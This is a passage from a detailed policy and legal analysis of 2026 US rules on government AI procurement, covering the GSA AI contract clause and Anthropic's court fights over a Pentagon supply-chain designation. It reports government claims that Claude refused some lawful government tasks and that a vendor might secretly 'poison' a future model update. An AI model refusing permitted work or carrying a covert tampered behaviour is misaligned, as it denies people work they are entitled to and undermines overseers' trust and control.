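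Small Wars Journal (2026) described Kelly's provision as a way to override a looser version of Directive 3000.09. If it became law, Hegseth could still revise the directive but could not make it looser than the statute. Every "any lawful use" contract would also become stricter, including those with vendors that never asked for limits, because uses the statute forbade would no longer be lawful.

The Senate text's surveillance provision would do less. It would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association found it less specific than the other Democratic proposals. An agency that profiled everyone might argue that it was not tracking any protected group. The provision also covers only the military, so the FBI or an immigration agency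 could still buy the same data and analyze it with the same models.

The House version has less on human control. ARI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate provisions, said in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft updated some policies on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen requirements for human oversight. The full House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

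In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on July 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected to taking up the bill as usual while Trump continued a war that Congress had not authorized, according to Legis1. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that in mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's version. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to put AI limits in the final bill. Negotiators from the two chambers would have to agree on a single text and could drop the Senate's AI provisions to do so.

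## Comments and the June 2026 revision

While Congress was considering limits on military AI, GSA dropped the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" from the second draft of its civilian clause, published on June 17, 2026. Business groups and civil liberties groups had both objected to the first draft.

### The first round of comments

GSA gave the public until March 20 to comment on its March 6 draft. On March 19 it moved the deadline to April 3 because companies had asked for more time, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. It also took the clause out of Refresh 31, the Schedule update due that spring, so Schedule contractors never had to accept the March wording. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA would consider the clause for Refresh 32 instead.

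In *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (Richards, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, agreed with GSA that agencies should be able to carry out their missions "without unnecessary constraints from industry." But it called the license too broad, because agencies could use a system for work its developer had never designed or tested it for, and the contractor might be liable for the results. Amodei makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, that a lawful use can still be beyond what a model does well.

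Richards also warned that the license could conflict with vendors' commercial terms. He asked GSA to limit use of a system to its documented capabilities and the vendor's commercial terms.

ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) gave examples of civilian uses that the advocacy group considered lawful but vendors' policies could forbid. A benefits agency could profile applicants from their language and lifestyle, then target those most likely to give up on an appeal. A department could continuously monitor its employees' communications and social media for signs of "disloyalty."

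ARI wrote that no current law prohibits profiling applicants in this way. That is probably too strong, since an agency can't lawfully deny a valid claim just because the applicant is unlikely to appeal. Using the profiles to decide whose claims to examine more closely would be harder to challenge.

ARI also argued that AI could leave courts and Congress too little time to react when an administration adopts a legally doubtful policy. Officials usually need months to carry out such a policy, but with AI an agency might finish in days, and people could lose their benefits before a judge rules. This is a good reason to worry about relying on courts alone. But usage policies mostly ban particular uses, so they would do little to slow down an agency whose project they allow.

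Four civil liberties and democracy groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), called the ban on refusals contradictory because a model's safety training may restrict many lawful uses, yet GSA did not require retraining. The two rules could have worked together, since a vendor could have removed its filters without retraining the model. But the groups were right that vendors would not have known how much they had to change. They predicted "the worst of both worlds," in which some vendors would remove safeguards and more responsible ones would stop selling to the government.

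Industry had many other complaints about the draft. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, addressed the ban on foreign AI first in its recommendations, followed by the exception for commercial products and contractors' intellectual property (BSA 2026).

GSA attributed its redraft as a whole to the comments, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It is hard to tell which objection to the license mattered most, but the license was also one of the easier terms for GSA to give up. The 2025 executive order required GSA to keep some neutrality rules but did not require the license, and the June draft is closer to Vought's April 2025 advice to base licensing rights on intended use.

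### The new license

The June draft still gives the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license," but only while the work under the contract or order lasts. Under new limits in paragraph (e)(2), quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the license is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. It is also "restricted to the commercially available features, Background Data, and functionality of the LLM" that the contract describes and the work requires, "unless specified otherwise." Background Data is proprietary material that the contractor already owns and the system uses, such as a knowledge base.

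For example, an agency that orders a model to summarize public comments on its regulations could not use it to rank visa applicants under the same order. The agency also could not use the license to demand a version without filters if the vendor did not sell one. The limit to commercially available features resembles the Chamber's request about documented capabilities. GSA did not adopt the other half of that request, which would have tied use to the vendor's commercial terms.

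The words "unless specified otherwise" allow a broader license. An agency that wanted to use a model for every lawful purpose could try to write that into an order, although the vendor could refuse to bid.

The June revision also dropped the ban on refusals, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA's new definition of an LLM system includes the system's "guardrails," so a vendor could argue that its filters are part of the product the agency licensed. But refusals that seemed partisan could still cause problems under the neutrality rules. Pullin and her colleagues advised contractors to check how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to keep a record of government-relevant requests that a model declines.

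### How much protection usage policies regained

The clause still overrode vendors' own terms. Under paragraph (c), its requirements "take precedence over conflicting provisions" in a contractor's policies and commercial agreements, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The narrower license leaves fewer conflicts with usage policies, but the number depends on each order's terms.

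Suppose a vendor's policy forbids monitoring people's political views, and a department wants to screen its employees for disloyalty, as in ARI's example. If the department bought the model to run an IT help desk, the license does not cover the screening. The vendor's policy also applies, because nothing in the clause contradicts it. Under the March draft, the vendor could not have relied on its policy to prohibit lawful screening.

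If the department places an order for the model specifically to screen employees, the order makes screening a licensed purpose. The ban on screening in the vendor's usage policy then conflicts with the license, and paragraph (c) gives the license priority. In that case, the usage policy protects the vendor no more than it did under the March draft.

The vendor might reply that it never sold the model for screening. The license covers features described in the order "and its accompanying documentation," and the vendor could argue that this documentation includes its usage policy. This argument seems weak because the passage is about features, and searching text is the same feature whatever the agency is looking for. GSA also listed "policies" among the documents the clause overrides.

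The vendor is better protected by reading the description of the work before bidding than by leaving its filters on. Venable advised AI providers with concerns about how agencies use their systems to pay attention to the scope of each contract or order. Leaving the filters on is risky if the vendor has already agreed to do the screening, because a vendor whose model refuses the work the agency ordered has failed to deliver. The agency could complain about that even without a specific ban on refusals.

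Many orders will be harder to classify. If a department buys a general-purpose assistant "to support the department's work," almost anything its staff do might fall within the order's scope. For that department, the June license would be nearly as broad as the March one. The revision helps vendors most when an agency buys a model for a specific task.

Some policies also set conditions on a use without banning it. For example, a vendor might allow its model to help assess benefit claims only if a person reviews each denial. The vendor could argue that this doesn't conflict with GSA's license, because the agency can still do the licensed work. The agency could answer that the license contains no such condition. The June wording quoted by Venable and the Coalition does not settle this.

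The developer has even less protection if a reseller takes the order, because the developer may never see the description of the work. The developer's usage policy would still bind the reseller through the contract between them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, asked GSA not to hold sellers liable when an AI provider refuses to change its standard terms. It also asked GSA to limit the override to provisions on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. That limit might have protected usage policies more than the narrower license did, because the override would no longer have applied to a ban on a particular use.

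The Coalition suggested that GSA instead negotiate terms directly with the leading AI developers and publish a list of approved companies. Small resellers would then not have been caught between GSA and the developers that write the usage policies.

GSA also removed the paragraph that had let an agency and a vendor revise parts of the clause for a particular order. Under the June draft, according to Pullin and colleagues, any adjustment needs the contracting officer's written authorization. The practical difference may be small, because the March draft also required the agency to agree to changes. But vendors lost an explicit invitation to negotiate. A vendor that wanted an exception for surveillance, for instance, would have to get it into the description of the work or rely on "unless specified otherwise."

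Even when a usage policy applies, the vendor may struggle to enforce it. The June draft still restricted vendors' employees from viewing government data during normal operations, so a vendor would rarely know that an agency had gone beyond its order. The Business Software Alliance (2026) also warned that the word "irrevocable" might stop a contractor from suspending access when a customer misuses a system, and it asked GSA to delete the word. A vendor could argue that the license doesn't cover misuse outside the order, but shutting off the department's account would also cut off the help desk, which the license does cover.

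### Other changes in the June draft

GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. It exempted models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models that are "incidental" to the main purpose of a purchase. Pullin and colleagues noted that the clause could still cover a consultant who uses a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency, if government data passes through the chatbot.

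At the same time, GSA extended the clause from the Schedule to all its contracts, including the government-wide contracts that other agencies use to buy technology and professional services. The Business Software Alliance wrote that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies place a substantial share of the orders under these government-wide contracts. A military office ordering through GSA would therefore get the narrower license by default, even though Hegseth's January memorandum calls for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The office could presumably ask for broader terms in the order.

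The March draft banned foreign AI components. In the June revision, GSA told contractors to "maximize the use of" models under US jurisdiction and control, and allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they did not create security risks or foreign control.

The June revision made the neutrality duty stricter by requiring contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and nonpartisan, where the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. GSA deleted the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, but the government could still test models with undisclosed benchmarks. The revision also capped contractors' liability for decommissioning costs at a percentage of the contract's value, with the contracting officer setting the percentage.

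GSA also replaced the single "Service Provider" category with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role has its own flowdown clause. Prime contractors had to use due diligence in choosing and overseeing these companies. They could show this by passing on the relevant clause or by getting a signed statement that the company had met the requirements. The Coalition replied that the large AI providers don't accept such clauses or sign such statements for individual customers.

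### The second round of comments

GSA held a public listening session on July 14 and accepted written comments until August 3. It asked five questions, about the clause's scope, data ownership and accountability, the four roles, the flowdown clauses, and foreign control of models. None was about the license or refusals.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that commenters filed more than 75 responses by the deadline. Most of the objections it reports were about who would be responsible for a model that someone else had built.

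Palantir, which runs data platforms that include other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause. It called holding a platform company responsible for models it does not control "irrational", and argued that the clause was incompatible with commercial practice and that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Palantir had a point about the practical effect, because agencies across the government buy through GSA's contracts, although GSA could answer that it was only setting terms for those contracts.

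Nvidia objected on behalf of companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a publisher may have no relationship with the government and never receive its data, yet the flowdown rules would give it duties it could not carry out. Nvidia concluded that the clause would exclude open models from government contracts. Microsoft raised similar concerns about open and third-party models and its own role in servicing them.

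The trade associations were more positive about the license. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower grant but called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Jim Carroll of PSC said the next day, "GSA listened, and it shows." The Coalition thanked GSA for considering industry's views but warned that the clause might still discourage contractors from using AI.

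The Business Software Alliance identified a conflict between GSA's flowdown requirements and a recent defense law, which bars the Pentagon from requiring extra clauses in subcontracts for commercial products unless they appear on an approved list. The Pentagon had not yet published the list. Once it did, any GSA flowdown clause missing from it would be unenforceable on military orders but still mandatory on civilian orders under the same contract. The association also cited a June 11 letter to GSA in which Senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd objected that prime contractors would be liable for AI subcontractors that have no direct contract with the government.

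The civil liberties groups EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn also filed a joint comment on August 3, which called the removal of the lawful-use provision one of the draft's substantial improvements. They asked GSA to delete the neutrality principles too, because the agency had not explained how developers should measure qualities such as "objectivity." They warned that an administration could use such vague standards to pressure companies into changing their models.

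None of these companies or groups is on record asking GSA to restore "any lawful Government purpose," and Will's account of the comments includes no such request. The Coalition did not ask for it in its detailed comment, and the Business Software Alliance wanted the license narrowed further. Some people in government may still have wanted the phrase back, since the agencies that would have benefited from a broad license can raise their concerns with GSA privately.

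### Was the June draft a proposed rule?

The Federal Register filed the June draft under the heading "proposed rule," and several law firms, including Letson and colleagues, called it that. But GSA described its action as "Proposal; request for comments" and titled the document a notice of listening sessions and request for comments. The official record lists no regulation identifier number, the code agencies normally use to track a rulemaking.

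GSA had left open whether to proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both, as another law firm, Parker Poe (2026), told clients. The June document is therefore better described as a draft for comment.

GSA could put the clause into force through a class deviation without having to answer Palantir's objection to its authority. In a formal rulemaking, an agency normally has to respond to significant comments when it publishes the final rule.

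## What the courts said about penalties for refusing the term

While GSA was revising its civilian clause, Anthropic was challenging the penalties it had received for refusing the military's term. On March 9, 2026, it filed one case in the federal district court in San Francisco and another in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It won most of the San Francisco case in August and lost the Washington case in September.

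Neither court ruled on whether the government may insist on an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic had challenged the penalties, not the term, and both courts seem to have assumed that the Pentagon could ask for it.

The two sides also agreed that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company that refuses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard the San Francisco case, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." But the Constitution limits the government's power to end a contract as punishment for criticism. At a hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

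The courts disagreed about whether the government may do more than stop buying from a company that refuses the term. Lin held that a broad set of penalties was illegal, while the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower one that keeps Claude out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

### Two laws and two cases

Hegseth based his March 3 decision to exclude Anthropic on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that attackers could reach military systems through the global technology supply chain. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

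| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
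| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require one in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay if the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the official must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic needed two cases because of the rules on where it could sue. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law gives a supplier 60 days to take its challenge to the D.C. Circuit. No other court may review an exclusion under that law, so Lin could not have ended Anthropic's exclusion. She could review the § 3252 designation, President Trump's directive to all agencies, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business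 with Anthropic.

### The first rulings, March and April

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the penalties that she had power to review. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from carrying out Trump's directive to stop using Claude, and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the § 3252 designation or Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude, and could still move to other suppliers by lawful means.

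The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On April 8, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's civil rights litigation database, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI during a war. They were deciding who should bear the harm while the case was pending, not whether the exclusion was legal. They also agreed to speed up the case. One of the judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later sided with Anthropic.

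MeriTalk reported that after these two rulings, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

The panel heard arguments on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

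### Judge Lin's judgment for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the refusal was not speech. Lin agreed that the government may respond to a refusal by buying from someone else. But Anthropic had also told the public why it refused, and she held that the First Amendment protects that explanation.

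Lin then found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking. When Hegseth announced the penalties, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Emil Michael wrote in the memorandum behind the designation that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years and praised the company throughout. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public.

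Lin also relied on the government's statement in its filings that it feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." She inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the term. That inference is debatable, because a company that accepted the term might never have lost the Pentagon's trust.

The government usually gets more leeway on speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply here. A customer can cancel a contract, but Trump and Hegseth had tried to bar Anthropic from the whole government and from private business with every military contractor.

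#### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not do this. Once a model is running on military systems, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

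Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or enforce the two bans technically, so it could have objected to a violation only after learning of it some other way.

The government eventually stopped defending the claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version, and that many other software suppliers could also tamper with an update. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It had also kept working with Anthropic. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

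#### The statute and the missing procedures

Lin read § 3252 as a law about "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." In her view, asking hard questions or negotiating stubbornly does not make a supplier an adversary, because if it did, the secretary could exclude anyone he found difficult.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered them. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the stated reasons for the designation were probably a pretext.

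The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, but argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about its access to deployed models.

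Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Four defendants, including the Social Security Administration, won outright because they had not acted on the directive. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on one statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps, but they lost on free speech and due process.

Lin decided to set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and to permanently bar agencies from carrying out the directive. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. As in March, she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

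### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on September 25 that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded Claude under § 4713. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it.

The majority's reading of the word "manipulate" is the most consequential part of the decision. Anthropic had argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, so the law should apply only to someone with bad intentions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny," another word in the definition, to mean declining to allow something. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic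 does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

A developer that trains its model to decline certain tasks fits that definition fairly easily. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and that its restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." A model trained this way might well refuse some lawful surveillance work, regardless of the contract's terms.

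The majority also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's bans covered an overseas operation. It said the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin had treated what seems to be the same episode, an executive's comment to a software vendor, as much less serious, partly because the Pentagon identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use.

The constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then letting the company contest it. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon "deemed essential," not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

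Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. As quoted by CCIA, she concluded that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

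### How the judges treated a vendor's restriction

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Judge Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the term | A commercial choice, which the Pentagon may answer by buying elsewhere | A commercial choice, and a valid reason for the exclusion | Not her subject |
| Explaining the refusal in public | Protected speech, and the real reason for the penalties | Not the reason for the exclusion | Not her subject |
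| Restricting what the product does | No evidence of sabotage | Evidence of risk, whatever the motive | Not a supply chain risk without deception |

Some of this disagreement comes from the different wording of the two laws. Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" who "manipulates" a product than as an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, so a judge could accept both results.

The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were examining why the same officials acted against the same company in the same week. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism caused the penalties, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the company's refusal to accept the term did. Lin's evidence of hostility is strongest for the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which were the broadest penalties and were not part of the D.C. Circuit's case. But in the memorandum that supported the formal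 designation, Michael also complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press.

The courts also emphasized different kinds of restriction. Lin mainly considered the two bans in the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce through the software. The D.C. Circuit put more weight on what Anthropic trains into the model. Both can be right about the technology, because training can make the model refuse a prompt that a contract alone would not block. But the majority's examples may be weak evidence about the military's version of Claude, because the best-known refusals, at the CDC, involved the ordinary commercial model.

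If the danger comes from how the model was trained, an "any lawful use" term does not remove it, because Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's contract on February 27 and delivered the same model.

### What remains in force

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive to stop using Claude | All federal agencies | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's order to end all business with Anthropic | Every company that works with the military | Illegal under the August judgment |
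| § 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | Illegal under the August judgment |
| § 4713 exclusion | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it | In force |

For military contractors, the limit depends on the customer. Suppose an engineering firm uses Claude to write software for both the Army and NASA. It has to stop using Claude on the Army project, but it can continue on the NASA project and in its own payroll department. Under Hegseth's original order, the firm would have had to stop using Claude altogether or give up its Army work.

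In practice some firms may still drop Claude completely, because keeping it away from one set of projects takes effort and a mistake could put a Pentagon contract at risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

Civilian agencies may buy and use Claude, and Anthropic reached a new agreement with GSA in October. Agencies don't have to use Claude and can still choose another model for ordinary reasons such as price or performance.

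### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the petition, reports that Anthropic accused the majority of giving the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's ruling.

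Full courts rarely rehear a panel's decision, but this petition may have a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, and expects it to take up this one too. Three cases are a small sample, and the court might be more cautious about military purchasing in wartime.

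The petition was still pending in November. It does not suspend the exclusion, which has applied since March because the court never blocked it. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, Anthropic would have to win before the Pentagon's contractors could count on using Claude again.

The San Francisco rulings could also change on appeal. Any appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's view of why the Pentagon acted. If the two appeals courts disagreed about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the issue.

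### What a vendor now risks by refusing

Before this dispute, a company that rejected the Pentagon's terms could normally expect to lose the sale. After the September ruling, it may also lose sales to other companies that use its product in Pentagon work. This risk matters most to developers such as Anthropic, which reached the military largely through partners' platforms.

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The surviving exclusion is narrower, so it should cost Anthropic less, but customers reacted to more than the legal details. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

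Speaking publicly gives a vendor only limited protection. Lin's judgment helps a company that can show officials punished it for what it said. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can cite the refusal itself as its reason, and officials who have read both opinions will presumably leave a company's press interviews out of their next memorandum.

The same reasoning could apply to companies that accepted the term. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters around its models, and under the majority's reading, a filter that blocks a lawful military request "denies" a function. The Pentagon has shown no sign of treating OpenAI as a risk, and the law does not require it to exclude anyone. But OpenAI would have less bargaining power in a dispute over a filter. Civilian agencies can also use § 4713 if they show a national security reason, so the ruling could affect vendors that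 never sell to the military.

CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, argues that the majority has turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. It says the ruling leaves technology companies less free to set their own commercial terms and less certain about the risks of working with the military. Under the decision, a company that openly states its restrictions before signing can be a supply chain risk, as can one that hides malicious code, even though the two behave very differently.

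The government responds that the military needs full control of anything it builds into sensitive systems. After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said this control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company," MeriTalk reported. AFPI, a policy institute that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, added that a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage.

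The government also argued that simply not buying from Anthropic would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. This is a real problem, but it doesn't necessarily justify a formal security designation. The Pentagon could require other models in the relevant contracts, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to offer ways to handle risky subcontractors.

CCIA's argument is most convincing for restrictions in a vendor's contract, because the Pentagon can read them and decide not to buy. The government has a better case on refusals that come from training. Lawfare reported that, at the hearing before Lin, the government raised the concern that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. No vendor can list in advance every request its model will decline, so the Pentagon can't fully assess that risk by reading a contract. It can reduce the risk by testing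 the model on the intended tasks, as it did with Claude before each deployment.

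## The clause in force since October 2026

GSA put its AI clause into force as a class deviation, without waiting for a formal rulemaking. On September 28, 2026, eight weeks after the second comment period closed, it added the final text of GSAR 552.239-7001 to RGO-2026-01, a memorandum that collects its deviations. Contracting officers had to use the clause in new contracts from October 19. According to Will, the officer in charge of an existing contract decides whether to add the clause.

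GSA first issued the memorandum in January, before it had an AI clause. In that version, GSA (2026) explained that a deviation may add language that an executive order or a White House budget office memorandum requires. Such directives require the clause's neutrality terms but not its override of vendors' usage policies, so GSA has more freedom to change the override.

### Which purchases and suppliers it covers

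The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems, and document and productivity tools among the products covered.

By its own terms, the clause is removed from the contract if the contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems. A company that uses an AI coding assistant to write ordinary software for an agency is therefore usually exempt, although the March draft arguably covered it. A consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot that the agency never uses is usually exempt too. A contracting officer can still identify such a tool as covered.

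The clause is broader than the June draft in one respect. The draft exempted models built into common commercial products such as word processors, but the October text expressly covers AI-enabled productivity tools. A word processor with an AI assistant probably falls outside the clause only if the agency doesn't need the assistant or doesn't use it on government data.

GSA also changed which suppliers the clause binds. It dropped the June draft's four roles and now defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model. Nvidia had asked for a similar change over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A company that publishes a model for anyone to download but never receives an agency's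 data should now have no duties under the clause.

Under a further exception, contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign origin and control for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Most well-known open models don't qualify, because their developers publish only the weights.

The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours. It can demonstrate compliance with flowdown terms in its subcontracts, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its vetting.

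### The license and the vendor's own terms

The June license, which covered only the work in each contract or order, probably carried over into the final clause. Will describes in some detail the changes GSA made after the June draft and lists none to the license. A return to "any lawful Government purpose" would also have been hard to overlook. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had welcomed the removal of the lawful-use provision in June, called the final text "a significant improvement" on the earlier versions.

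This evidence is indirect, and a small edit, such as tightening or loosening the June draft's "unless specified otherwise" exception, could change how easily an agency can obtain broader rights. A vendor should therefore check the license paragraph in the memorandum before it bids.

The clause still takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and commercial agreements. GSA now names the documents this covers, including terms of service, click-through agreements and "browse-wrap" agreements, which visitors are deemed to accept by using a website. According to Wiley's alert, the override has exceptions, so a vendor that relies on a particular document should check them.

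Suppose an agency orders a model to help investigate benefit fraud. Halfway through the contract, the developer adds a ban on fraud investigations to the usage policy on its website. Under ordinary commercial terms, the agency might accept the ban by continuing to use the model. Under the clause, the agency can probably ignore the ban because it conflicts with the work the agency ordered. The vendor could still rely on a ban on facial recognition, which would not conflict with that order.

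Even a valid ban may be hard to police. Under the October text, companies that provide services such as cloud hosting, technical support and security may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Checking whether an agency has broken the vendor's own rules is probably not part of performing the contract, though a vendor could argue that some monitoring is needed for security.

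### Notice of weaker guardrails

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, substantially increases bias or makes the model less accurate. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the clause, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harms the contractor found.

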